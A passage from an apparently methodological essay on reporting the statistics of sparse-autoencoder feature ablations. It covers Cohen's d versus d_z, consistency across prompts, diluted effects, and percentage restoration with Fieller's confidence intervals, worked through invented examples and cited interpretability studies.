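This makes the usual verbal labels misleading. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a standardised difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For two separate groups, the standardised difference (Cohen's d) is the gap between the group averages divided by the SD of individual scores. On that scale the invented drop is 0.017, about one twelfth of Cohen's value for a small effect. A researcher who applied the same labels to the d_z of 0.40 would report a nearly medium effect.

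In an example from Lakens (2013), *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, ten ratings of one film average 8.7 and ten ratings of another average 7.7. If 20 different people gave the ratings, d is 1.13. If the same ten people rated both films, the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.73 and d_z is 1.50, about a third larger than d. In the invented ablation, d_z is 24 times as large as the change measured in baseline SDs.

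The misreading still occurs. *Adaptive Dual Residual U-Net with Attention Gate and Multiscale Spatial Attention Mechanisms* (2026), which compares two networks for image segmentation, divides the mean difference by the SD of the differences, labels the result Cohen's d and gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as benchmarks. Lakens considers those benchmarks arbitrary even for separate groups, and prefers comparing an effect with others in the same literature and explaining its practical consequences. A reliable reduction in suicides, for example, matters even at a d of 0.1. Glaser, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*, propose replacing fixed benchmarks with the spread of effect sizes in one's own field. For ablations, the nearest equivalent is the spread of raw drops from ablating other features on the same prompts.

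Lakens generally recommends dividing the mean difference by the average of the two conditions' SDs, partly because readers can calculate d_z themselves from t and the number of pairs. But he defends d_z where the difference within one individual is the natural thing to study, such as how much people slow down after making a mistake. Ablation is similar, because researchers want to know how scores change on the same prompts rather than how they differ between two sets of prompts. So d_z is a fair description of how the drops compare with their own variation, but it does not measure their size.

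Interpretability papers also report Cohen's d for a feature's activations, which measures how well the feature distinguishes two kinds of text, not the effect of ablating it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked SAE features by how strongly their activations differed between reasoning text and other text. The average d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across settings, which the paper describes as medium to large. Cohen's benchmarks suit this comparison because the texts form two separate groups.

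A feature can rank high on a statistic calculated without any intervention and still have little effect when ablated. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, had Gemma-2-9B complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked 39 features by such a statistic, calculated from activations and outputs. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although that ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. They selected this example afterwards because it showed the contrast, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

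### A consistent average and consistent prompts

Researchers often call an effect "consistent" when it has a tiny p-value. The word can mean that the average is precise, so another sample of prompts would give nearly the same one. It can also mean that the change has the same direction on most prompts. Adding prompts makes the average more precise, but it doesn't change the share of prompts on which the effect reverses.

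If the paired differences follow a bell curve, the share of prompts that move in the same direction as the average is Φ(d_z), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d_z.

| d_z | Prompts moving with the average | Prompts moving against it | t with 1,000 independent prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 54% | 46% | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 42% | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 66% | 34% | 12.6 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 31.6 |
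| 2.0 | 98% | 2% | 63.2 |

The invented feature has a d_z of 0.40, so removing it raises the logit difference on about a third of the prompts, even though the p-value is below 10⁻³³. If d_z were 0.1, the result would still be clearly significant, but the logit difference would be almost as likely to rise as to fall on any one prompt.

Except for any caused by rounding, these reversals are all effects of the feature, whereas in an experiment on people some would be measurement noise.

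The share also depends on whether we count prompts or templates. The 20 invented template averages have an SD of 0.028, so their d_z is 0.71, and we would expect about 5 of the 20 templates to show an average rise. The same data can therefore show a fall in two thirds of prompts and three quarters of templates.

Counting the signs of the differences is better than inferring them from d_z. For the ten people who rated both films, Lakens uses a normal distribution to calculate a 93% chance that a viewer prefers the higher-rated film. This implies a 7% chance of the opposite preference and no chance of a tie. In his data, eight people preferred the higher-rated film, two rated the films equally and nobody preferred the other one. Ablation data can have many ties because the feature may be inactive on many prompts. A change smaller than the numerical noise floor should also count as a tie, because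 its sign may only reflect rounding.

### Different distributions behind one average

Here are three ways the 1,000 invented drops could be distributed. All three have a mean of 0.020, an SD of 0.050, a d_z of 0.40 and a t of 12.6. Negative percentiles are rises.

| Distribution of the drops (invented example) | Drop / no change / rise | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
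| Bell curve | 66% / 0% / 34% | −0.062 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| 138 prompts drop by 0.145, the rest do not change | 14% / 86% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 900 prompts drop by 0.037, 100 rise by 0.130 | 90% / 0% / 10% | −0.130 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

These would be three different findings. The bell curve describes a feature whose influence is weak and varies in direction. A drop of 0.145 on 138 prompts suggests that the model uses the feature only in certain sentences, so the next step is to read those sentences. In the last row, removing the feature usually does slight harm but occasionally helps by several times as much.

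The mean and SD can't distinguish a small drop on most prompts from a large drop on a few. A researcher should therefore also use the existing data to report the share of prompts with a drop, no change and a rise, give a few percentiles, and plot the paired differences. A histogram with a line at zero is enough, but a plot with one dot per prompt, grouped by template, would also show whether a few templates produce most of the effect.

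Cho and colleagues report how many features pass a threshold as well as the average effect, which gives some indication of consistency. In their data on single-token features, ablating a feature for a content noun changed that token's logit by an average of −0.063, but only 13% of these features had an effect larger than 0.1 in either direction. If the other 87% averaged zero, the 13% would have to average about −0.48. For features that represent numbers and digits, the mean was −0.522 and 58% passed the threshold. They also report the direction of the effect for one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, where ablation lowered the token's logit for 88.3% of 2,872 features. These percentages count features, and each feature's effect is an average over many positions, so ablating a feature in the 88.3% could still raise the logit in many individual passages.

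### Effects that occur on only some prompts

A large effect on a few prompts becomes a small average over all prompts. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives an example from indirect object identification (IOI), the task in Zhang and Nanda's experiment. One name appears twice in the sentence, and GPT-2 small has to answer with the other. The prompts drew on a pool of 16 names. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the activations at the last position in layer 9. For each name, the SAE had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the correct answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated, wrong name.

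Munigety then ablated ten of these features one at a time. On prompts where the feature's preferred name was the answer, the logit difference fell by an average of 0.67. On other prompts it barely moved. If all 16 names are equally frequent, the average drop over all prompts is 0.67 / 16, or about 0.04. The feature has a substantial influence on one name, but someone who saw only the overall average might conclude that it has a weak influence everywhere.

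Munigety measured a larger average effect over all prompts. Ablating the single most selective feature lowered the mean from 3.71 to 3.60, a drop of 0.11, and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%. If only one name in 16 were affected, the effect on that name's prompts would have to be about 1.8 logits to produce this drop, but the largest of the ten measured effects was 1.16. A small test set could explain the gap, since the name might have appeared by chance in more than 1 in 16 prompts. An accuracy of 98.4% would fit one wrong answer in 64 prompts, in which case the change in accuracy would be very weak evidence of an effect.

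The t-statistic hides this dilution, because it hardly responds to it. Suppose the invented experiment adds 9,000 prompts on which the feature is inactive and the drop is therefore zero. If all prompts are independent:

| Prompts (invented example) | Mean drop | SD of the drops | d_z | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 with the feature active | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 12.6 |
| The same 1,000 plus 9,000 inactive | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.12 | 11.8 |

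The mean falls to a tenth of its value, but t falls by only 6%. t stays above 11.7 however many inactive prompts the researcher adds, because the zeros from those prompts lower the standard error almost as much as they lower the mean.

Which average to report depends on the claim. If the claim is about what a feature does when it is active, such as raising "are" over "is" after a plural noun, the average over active prompts is the relevant one. If the claim is about how much the model depends on the feature in a whole task or in ordinary text, inactive prompts belong in the average, because the feature's rarity is part of the answer. The same applies when ranking features that are active at different rates. For zero ablation the two averages differ only by a factor:

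mean over all prompts = share of prompts with the feature active × mean over active prompts

If a report gives the share and one of the means, readers can calculate the other mean. This doesn't work for mean ablation, which also changes the prompts on which the feature was inactive, so those prompts have to stay in the analysis.

"Active" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the ablation's result, such as an activation above a fixed threshold in the unablated run. Some selection rules also use the size of the effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes a feature only if it is active on at least 8 images in each of two sets and if ablating it changes the output by at least one ten-thousandth of the output's size. This minimum is necessary because the paper later divides by the effect, which could otherwise be close to zero. Guo and colleagues similarly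 leave out ablations with no effect when they report that a gradient-based estimate predicts the sign of the change in 91 to 97% of cases. Both filters are sensible for those purposes, but a percentage calculated after filtering describes only the remaining cases, so readers also need to know how many were excluded.

Even the average over active prompts is not a fixed property of a feature. When Munigety changed the sentence to "After … arrived at the …, it was … who handed a … to", the ten features were still strongly active, at 10 to 20% below their usual level. Their average effect fell by more than half, from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. (The 0.89 comes from a different experiment from the 0.67 above, with prompts of the same kind, so the figure is uncertain even before the wording changes.)

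### Choosing subgroups without fooling oneself

Dilution can also occur within a task that looks uniform. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes an SAE feature that seemed quite important for the IOI task when its effect was averaged over all prompts. In some prompts the name that is the answer comes first ("When Mary and John went …, John gave …"), and in others the repeated name does ("When John and Mary went …, John gave …"). The feature's activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first. The post also gives an example from steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push its answers in one direction. The average response rose smoothly, but a substantial fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way.

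In the discussion below the post, the author recommends reporting the variance next to the mean. This helps but isn't sufficient, because the three invented distributions above have identical variances. The author also suggests measuring how much of the variance a suspected factor explains. Suppose the invented drop were 0.040 in one sentence format and zero in another, with 500 prompts in each. The format would explain only 0.020² / 0.050², or 16%, of the variance, but the correct description of the feature would change from a weak effect on the task to an effect in one format only.

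The author also warns that testing one possible factor after another resembles p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. If a researcher divides the prompts in 20 unrelated ways, none of which matters, and tests each at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Removing prompts until the variance looks small has the same problem.

This objection applies less to the IOI feature than it might seem, because the evidence for the split came from where the feature was active, not from a search for the subgroup with the largest ablation effect. The researcher can also choose the subgroups in advance, or look for them in half of the prompts and test them in the other half. Guo and colleagues did something close to this when they grouped prompts by task, answer and length in tokens, selected candidate features on 7,063 prompts, and estimated effects on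 1,755 others. Their groups were so fine that each had at most eleven prompts for estimation, too few to say much about any single group.

### When the logits move but the answer doesn't

Ablating a feature can change the logits consistently without changing the model's decisions. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft and trained an SAE on the classifier's final feature stage. Sharma then selected eight features that corresponded to visible parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and set each to zero throughout the image, testing it on the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly.

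Suppressing the selected features lowered the logit of the correct class by 0.098 on average. The margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, fell by 0.113. Suppressing random features had almost no effect on either. The predicted class did not change in any of the 400 tests of the selected features, and the probability of the correct class fell by less than 0.001 on average.

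Here too, individual features varied widely around the average, with drops in the correct logit ranging from 0.012 to 0.237. For a feature active on airliner windows, the correct logit fell by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, because the strongest competing class's logit also fell, by about 0.058. For a feature specific to the Boeing 747, the margin fell by more than the correct logit (0.352 against 0.237), because the competing logit rose. Sharma used only the strongest activations, so these figures probably overstate the features' effects on a typical image where they are active.

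Zero flips in 400 tests is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sharma also blurred parts of the images, and blurring the single most relevant patch lowered the margin by 0.623 and changed 1.5% of predictions. If flips are roughly proportional to the drop in margin, a drop of 0.113 would change about 0.3% of predictions, or one in 400, so seeing none is unsurprising. Blurring the patch together with its neighbours lowered the margin by 4.9 and changed 22% of predictions, so a large enough change does alter the classifier's decisions.

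A researcher who wants to know whether the ablation changes the model's answers can use prompts on which the model is nearly undecided. Suppose the invented experiment used 1,000 prompts with baseline logit differences spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, and the same distribution of drops. About 32 answers would go from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, compared with almost none on the original prompts. Accuracy would fall by about 2 percentage points, but only on prompts selected because the model was nearly undecided.

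## How is percentage restoration calculated, and when does it mislead?

The invented feature changes the logit difference by 0.020, which is small whether measured in logits, baseline SDs or flipped answers. Researchers often divide a change like this by another change, such as the damage from removing a whole group of features, and report the result as a percentage. That percentage can be large if the other change is small too.

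### The formula and its variants

The calculation uses three values of the metric. The reference value usually comes from an unmodified run. The shifted value comes from a run in which something has moved the metric away from the reference. The third value comes from the shifted run with an intervention added, and restoration measures how far the intervention moves the metric back:

restoration = (metric after intervention − shifted metric) / (reference metric − shifted metric)

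The denominator is the reference gap. A restoration of 0% means the intervention did not change the metric, and 100% means it closed the whole gap.

Suppose the researcher ablates ten features that are active on plural nouns, including the invented one, and the average logit difference falls from 3.50 to 3.40. Putting the invented feature back, while the other nine stay ablated, raises the average to 3.42. The restoration is (3.42 − 3.40) / (3.50 − 3.40), or 20%. (Putting a feature back into a damaged model need not have the same effect as removing it from an intact one. The example assumes that both changes are 0.020, with the same standard error.)

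Several measures in interpretability have this form:

| Measure | Shifted run | Intervention | Reference run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patching recovery | corrupted prompt | copy in an activation from the clean prompt | clean prompt |
| Repair of ablation damage | component ablated | put its original activation back, often at some positions only | no ablation |
| Circuit faithfulness | all features ablated | keep the features in the circuit | full model |
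| Loss recovered | activation set to zero | insert the SAE's reconstruction | unmodified model |

The formula works with any numerical metric. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies it to the numerical predictions of a transformer for tables. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies it to the logit difference and, separately, to the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers. Each of these metrics has its own reference gap, so 30% restoration on one may not be comparable to 30% on another.

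### Below 0%, above 100%, and shares that do not add up

Percentage restored can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, although the name suggests a share of a fixed total. In the invented example, the restoration would be −10% if the intervention had lowered the average from 3.40 to 3.39, and 130% if it had raised the average to 3.53.

Published values can be far above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used circuits of SAE features to explain how a model reads garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. The circuit for one type of sentence had a faithfulness of 0.20, and the circuit for another had 3.48. A value of 3.48 means that the circuit on its own overshoots the full model, not that it explains the behaviour better than a circuit with a value of 1. Either the circuit leaves out something that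 normally holds the effect back, or the gap in the denominator was small, or both.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when patching one part of a model's state can have a larger effect than patching the entire state at the same place. If the state is split into perpendicular parts and the model responds roughly linearly to small changes, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed 100% only if the rest of the state pushes the output the other way. The paper cites a published sentiment direction that scored 109.8% on a logit-difference metric, where patching the whole state scored exactly 100%.

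Some of these excesses come from how researchers find the part they patch. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching such a direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole input, rather than to make the effect as large as possible, most of the excess disappeared.

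The same linear argument applies to SAE features in one layer, even if their directions are not perpendicular. The difference between the reference activation and the shifted one is the sum of the differences in each feature's contribution, plus the difference in the SAE's error. If the later layers were linear, the shares would add up to 100%, counting the error's share and any negative ones. For example, three shares could be 80%, 60% and −40%, and reporting only the positive ones would give a total of 140%.

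Even when every feature is included, the individual restoration percentages may not add up to 100%, because later layers are not linear. If either of two features is enough for the right answer, restoring each one alone might give 90%, and restoring both 100%. If the model needs both, restoring each one alone might give 5%. Self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one, also keeps the percentages from adding up correctly. An early feature can also act through one in a later layer, and both percentages then include the same effect.

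### The same shift against two reference gaps

The 20% above depends on the choice to compare the feature with nine others like it. The researcher could have created a larger gap by replacing each plural noun with a word that has the same form in singular and plural, such as "sheep". Suppose this lowers the average logit difference to 0.50, and writing the feature's clean activation into the corrupted run again raises it by 0.020.

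| Shifted run (invented example) | Reference gap | Rise | Restoration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten plural features ablated | 3.50 − 3.40 = 0.10 | 0.020 | 20% |
| Plural noun replaced | 3.50 − 0.50 = 3.00 | 0.020 | 0.7% |

Both percentages are correct. The first compares the feature with a small group of features whose joint removal hardly affects the model. The second compares it with nearly everything the model learns from the noun's plural form. In both cases the feature multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by 1.02. "The feature restores 20% of the effect" would mislead most readers unless they also knew that the effect was 0.10 logits.

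*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) plots one control in logits instead of percentage restoration, because the control's clean and corrupted runs have almost the same logit difference. The paper studies a sequence of tokens that makes a model switch languages, and the control scrambles the sequence so that it doesn't trigger the switch. Dividing by the small gap between the two runs would turn any slight fluctuation into an enormous percentage, whereas the line plotted in logits is flat.

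### How uncertain is the 20%?

A small reference gap also makes the percentage imprecise. The rise of 0.020 has a standard error of 0.0063, which accounts for the similarity of prompts within the 20 templates. Suppose the gap of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.04, and the errors in the two numbers are unrelated. The gap's 95% interval then runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, so a rise of 0.020 could be anywhere from 11% to more than 90% of the gap. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the rise.

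The standard way to combine both uncertainties is Fieller's method, from 1940. It tests every possible share s in turn. If s is the true share, then the true rise minus s times the true gap is exactly zero. So the researcher calculates this difference from the data and divides it by its standard error:

T = (rise − s · gap) / √(SE_rise² − 2 · s · cov + s² · SE_gap²)

SE_rise and SE_gap are the standard errors of the rise and the gap, and cov is the covariance between the two estimates, which is zero here. The 95% interval contains every s for which T lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

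| Candidate share (invented example) | Rise − share × gap | Standard error | T | In the interval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.0066 | 2.27 | no |
| 20% | 0 | 0.0102 | 0 | yes |
| 50% | −0.030 | 0.0210 | −1.43 | yes |
| 90% | −0.070 | 0.0365 | −1.92 | yes |
| 100% | −0.080 | 0.0405 | −1.98 | no |

Solving for the exact limits gives an interval from about 7% to 97%. With only 20 templates, however, the multiplier should be 2.09 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to between 6% and 128%. The gap of 3.00 doesn't have this problem. Even if its standard error were 0.20, the interval for the 0.7% would run only from 0.3% to 1.1%.

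If the standard error of the small gap were 0.06 instead of 0.04, the interval would have no upper limit. The gap would be only 1.67 standard errors from zero, so the true gap could plausibly be close to zero, and dividing 0.020 by a gap that small can give an arbitrarily large share. The true gap could also be slightly negative, and Fieller's method would exclude only the shares between −110% and 6%. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) describes three cases. If the denominator differs significantly from zero, the set is an ordinary interval. If it does not, the set is unbounded but usually still excludes some values, as it does here. If the numerator is also too close to zero, the set excludes nothing.

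Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, cites a theorem showing that any method that always gives two finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated 5%. An unbounded interval is therefore not a good reason to replace Fieller's method with one of these, even though it looks like a failure. Reporting the ratio only when Fieller's interval is bounded doesn't help either, because intervals selected this way can also have very poor coverage.

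### Shortcuts and the bootstrap

The delta method, which Franz calls the Taylor method, treats the ratio as a straight line near the estimate. If the two estimates have no covariance, the squares of their relative errors add up:

(SE_ratio / ratio)² ≈ (SE_rise / rise)² + (SE_gap / gap)²

The relative error is 0.315 for the rise and 0.40 for the gap, so the ratio has a relative error of 0.51 and a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The resulting interval is symmetric, but the true uncertainty is not, because the ratio grows without limit as the gap shrinks towards zero.

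An even simpler shortcut divides the rise and its standard error by the estimated gap, as if that gap were known exactly. Franz found this practice in several published experiments and advises against it. The shortcut fails when the gap has a larger relative error than the rise, as it does here.

With the cluster bootstrap, the researcher divides the average rise by the average gap in each resample. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios are the limits of the 95% confidence interval. The next table compares the methods, using a multiplier of 1.96 and assuming that the bootstrap averages are normally distributed.

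| 95% interval for the 20% (invented example) | SE of gap 0.04 | SE of gap 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap treated as exact | 8% to 32% | 8% to 32% |
| Delta method | 0% to 40% | −7% to 47% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 6% to 83% | about −100% to 160% |
| Fieller's method | 7% to 97% | below −110% or above 6% |

Franz's simulations suggest that the delta method and ordinary bootstraps are reliable if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator. Here it is 40% of the denominator even in the better case. In one published dataset that Franz reanalysed, the denominator was only just significant. Fieller's method gave an upper confidence limit of 498 for the ratio, while every other method he applied gave one below 10.

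*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) also found that when the denominator is close to zero, delta-method intervals can miss the true value too often, even in fairly large samples and with no warning in the output. It found the percentile bootstrap more trustworthy in such cases. This is compatible with Franz's rule, because the better of the two methods can still be too optimistic. Hwang proposed a different bootstrap in 1995, which resamples the statistic T instead of the ratio and then solves for the share as Fieller's method does. Hwang's method can give unbounded intervals, and Franz recommends it where the averages do not follow a bell curve.

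More data would narrow the intervals from all of these calculations. With 320 templates instead of 20, the standard errors would shrink by a factor of four, and Fieller's interval would run from 16% to 26%. The percentage would then be fairly precise, but the rise would still be 0.020 logits.

### Covariance from a shared run

Assuming no covariance was a simplification. The rise and the gap usually vary together because both subtract the same shifted run. If ablating the ten features lowers the metric unusually far in one template, the gap in that template is larger, and the restored feature also has more room to raise the metric.

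Fieller's interval for the invented 20% restoration narrows from 7–97% to 9–69% if the two estimates correlate at 0.5, and widens to 5–124% if they correlate at −0.5. The correlation doesn't affect whether the interval is bounded, which depends only on the gap and its standard error.

A researcher can compute Fieller's interval without estimating the covariance separately, because the calculation can be done within each template. For each candidate share s, the researcher subtracts s times the gap from the rise in every template, then uses a one-sample t-test to check whether the 20 results have a mean of zero. The spread of these results already reflects how the rise and the gap vary together, so the shares that the test does not reject form Fieller's interval.

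### Averaging before or after dividing

So far, the calculation has averaged the rises and the gaps first and then divided. A researcher could instead calculate a percentage for every prompt and average the percentages. The two can differ wildly. These three prompts have the same average rise and gap as the full invented experiment:

| Prompt (invented example) | Rise | Gap | Restoration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
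| The keys to the cabinet | 0.010 | 0.100 | 10% |
| The labels on the bottle | 0.030 | 0.198 | 15% |
| The doors of the house | 0.020 | 0.002 | 1,000% |
| Average of the column | 0.020 | 0.100 | 342% |

The ratio of the averages is 0.020 / 0.100, or 20%, but the average of the ratios is 342%, almost entirely because of the third prompt. Changing that prompt's gap from 0.002 to −0.002 would change the average of the ratios to −325% but leave the ratio of the averages at about 20%.

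The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the per-prompt percentages, with each prompt's gap as its weight. The third prompt gets less than 1% of the weight, so it can't dominate the average, but its rise of 0.020 is still a third of the total rise.

Adding more prompts does not make the average of ratios reliable. Von Luxburg and Franz point out that if the gaps are normally distributed, the ratio for one prompt has no defined expected value, so the average does not converge as prompts are added. In Franz's simulations, averages of individual ratios were biased and more variable than the ratio of averages, and the intervals around them became less accurate as the sample grew. Trimming the most extreme 25% of values reduced the variability but not the bias.

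*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows the problem for a circuit thought to perform the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The percentage calculated from averages over prompts was lower than the average of the per-prompt percentages, and some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The paper interprets the spread across prompts as evidence that the circuit matches the full model on average but not on many individual prompts. That is probably partly right, but near-zero denominators also produce scores this extreme.

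Averaging percentages remains common. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, calculates a recovery rate for each of 500 template combinations, in both patching directions, and reports the mean. This does no harm if every gap is large, but readers need to see the distribution of gaps to judge whether that is so.

One legitimate reason to calculate a percentage for each prompt is to learn whether the feature restores a similar share everywhere. A plot of each prompt's rise against its gap shows this better than an average. If the share is constant, the points lie along a line through the origin, and its slope is the share. If the rise is about 0.020 whether the gap is 0.10 or 3.00, as in the earlier example, the points form a flat line, and the rise in logits describes the feature better than any percentage. Franz repeats an old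 warning from statistics that a ratio is a faulty standard of comparison when the line does not pass through the origin.

### Leaving out prompts with small gaps

The obvious remedy, excluding prompts whose gap is below some minimum, also changes what is measured. Without the third invented prompt, the average of the ratios falls from 342% to about 13%, and the ratio of the averages falls from 20% to about 13%. Both figures now measure how much the feature restores where the shift had a clear effect, rather than over all prompts.

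The choice of cut-off can also bias the result. Keeping only prompts with a gap above +0.05 removes all the negative gaps but none of the unusually large positive ones, so the average gap rises and the percentage tends to fall. Researchers who use a cut-off should fix it before looking at the intervention results and also report the ratio of averages for the full set.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* applies a minimum effect size to features instead of prompts. The minimum was one ten-thousandth of the output's size, and every sampled feature passed it, so none were excluded. The paper compares the change from ablating a feature with the change from ablating its closest match in another SAE. It sums the squared difference between the two changes over all images, then divides by the squared size of the first change, also summed over all images. Summing before dividing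 keeps single images with almost no effect from distorting the ratio.

A minimum that low prevents division by zero, but the denominator may still be too small to matter or too imprecise to divide by. For a gap in logits, a more useful minimum would require the gap to be at least three times its standard error (Franz's rule) and at least as large as the smallest gap the researcher considers important.

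### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use a similar ratio, the proportion mediated, in mediation analysis. They split the total effect of an exposure on an outcome into a direct effect and an indirect effect that acts through an intermediate variable, then divide the indirect effect by the total effect. *Association between life's crucial 9 and sarcopenia*, a study of muscle loss, estimated the proportion mediated at 48.5%, with a 95% interval from −429% to 776%. The total effect in the fully adjusted model was not significant.

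*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that over a third of them reported a proportion mediated. The review lists three weaknesses of this ratio. Earlier simulations had found it unstable with fewer than 500 participants, and 21 of the reviewed papers had samples that small. It can fall below zero or exceed one. It can also be large when the underlying effects are too small to matter clinically. The invented example of 20% of 0.10 logits has the same problem. In simulations from *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, the proportion mediated was implausible when there was no total effect and varied greatly when the total effect was weak.

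The reliability of percentage restoration depends on how many standard errors separate the denominator from zero, so the threshold of 500 should not be applied to the number of prompts. The invented experiment has 1,000 prompts, but its denominator is only 2.5 standard errors from zero.

Epidemiologists have also tried some of the remedies discussed above. In *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood*, the ratios within individual bootstrap samples were unstable, so the researchers averaged the indirect and total effects over all the samples before dividing. Fieller's method gave very similar intervals. The paper on *LiMA*, a method for genetic data, recommends considering the direct and indirect effects separately. It also says that the delta method exaggerates the variance when the total effect is close to zero. The delta method can make intervals either too wide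 or too narrow because its formula uses the estimated total effect as the denominator. If that estimate is very near zero by chance, the interval becomes enormous, and if it is too far from zero, the interval is too narrow.

### Restoring 119% of a small loss

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports high restoration percentages for small drops in log-probability. Quirke ablated attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. Quirke then restored the heads' original activations at either the prompt or the answer positions and calculated the percentage of the drop that this reversed.

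In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on questions such as whether a number is odd or even, two of the heads had these results:

| Head | Damage from ablation | Repaired at prompt positions | Repaired at answer positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0H5 | 0.118 nats | 100.3% | −1.9% |
| L14H12 | 0.103 nats | 10.0% | 118.9% |

A nat is a unit of natural-log probability. A loss of 0.103 nats means the probability of the correct answer fell by about 10% of its value, for example from 50% to 45%. The 118.9% repair from the head's activation is 0.122 nats, which puts the log-probability about 0.02 nats above its original value. The −1.9% for the other head is a further loss of about 0.002 nats.

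For comparison, ablating five heads in a Qwen model worsened its performance on questions about clock times by 1.875 nats, and restoring them at the prompt positions repaired 72.2% of that, or 1.35 nats. This is about eleven times the size of the 118.9% repair, yet ranking by percentage would put the smaller repair first.

Quirke gives no intervals for these percentages, and each group of questions has 25 items. If the figures for L14H12 come from 25 independent items, Fieller's interval is finite only if the SD of the damage across items is below about 0.25 nats. An overshoot of 0.02 nats could easily be noise. The repairs at the two sets of positions also add up to more than 100%. They total 129% for L14H12 and 120% for the Qwen heads, where the answer positions repaired 47.8%. A small denominator can't be the main reason for the excess in the Qwen heads.

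Some percentages in Quirke's table have footnotes showing that the best result came from different positions than the column heading suggests, such as only the second half of the prompt. Picking the best of several ranges raises the percentage. The 100.3% and 118.9% have no such footnote, so this selection is not why they are high.

Quirke doesn't treat full restoration as proof of a head's role. Patching L0H5's activation from one prompt into another that asked for a different property of the number raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by only 0.001. The head's activation can undo the damage from removing the head without carrying the requested computation to another prompt.

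### Which baseline for "loss recovered"?

A reference gap can also be so large that almost everything scores well. This can happen with loss recovered, which measures how well an SAE preserves a model's predictions. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better. Researchers replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, measure how much the loss rises, and compare that with the rise from setting the activation to zero.

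In an invented example, two SAEs are trained on the same layer. Setting that layer's activation to zero raises the loss from 2.50 to 12.50, while replacing it with its mean raises the loss to 6.50.

| Invented SAEs | Loss | Increase | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE A | 2.70 | 0.20 | 98% | 95% |
| SAE B | 2.90 | 0.40 | 96% | 90% |

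Critics of the zero baseline argue that zeroing activations damages the model so much, especially in the residual stream, that a high percentage means little. Some suspect that substituting GPT-2 for GPT-4 would recover about 90% of the loss on this scale but only a small fraction of GPT-4's abilities.

Defenders of zero ablation mostly agree that zero is a poor baseline, but they value continuity with earlier results. Mean ablation also requires choosing a dataset to average over. The baseline hardly matters when comparing two SAEs at the same place in the same model. In the table, SAE B leaves twice as much loss unrecovered as SAE A under either baseline. The baseline does matter when someone treats 98% as an absolute measure of quality, or compares an SAE for the residual stream with one for an attention layer, where zero ablation usually increases the loss much less.

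A proposed alternative converts the increase in loss into compute, by estimating how much less compute would be needed to train a model with the same loss as the one containing the SAE. This is easier to interpret, but it requires precise estimates of how loss falls with training compute. A simpler solution is to publish the original loss, the loss with the SAE and the loss under ablation, so that readers can apply any baseline they like.

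A restoration percentage, like every percentage of this kind, should appear with its numerator and denominator, each in the metric's own units and with an interval. For the invented feature and its 20 templates, the report would give a rise of 0.020 logits (95% interval 0.007 to 0.033) out of a gap of 0.10 logits (0.016 to 0.184), or 20% (6% to 128% by Fieller's method, assuming no covariance between the rise and the gap).

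## What should the effect be compared with?

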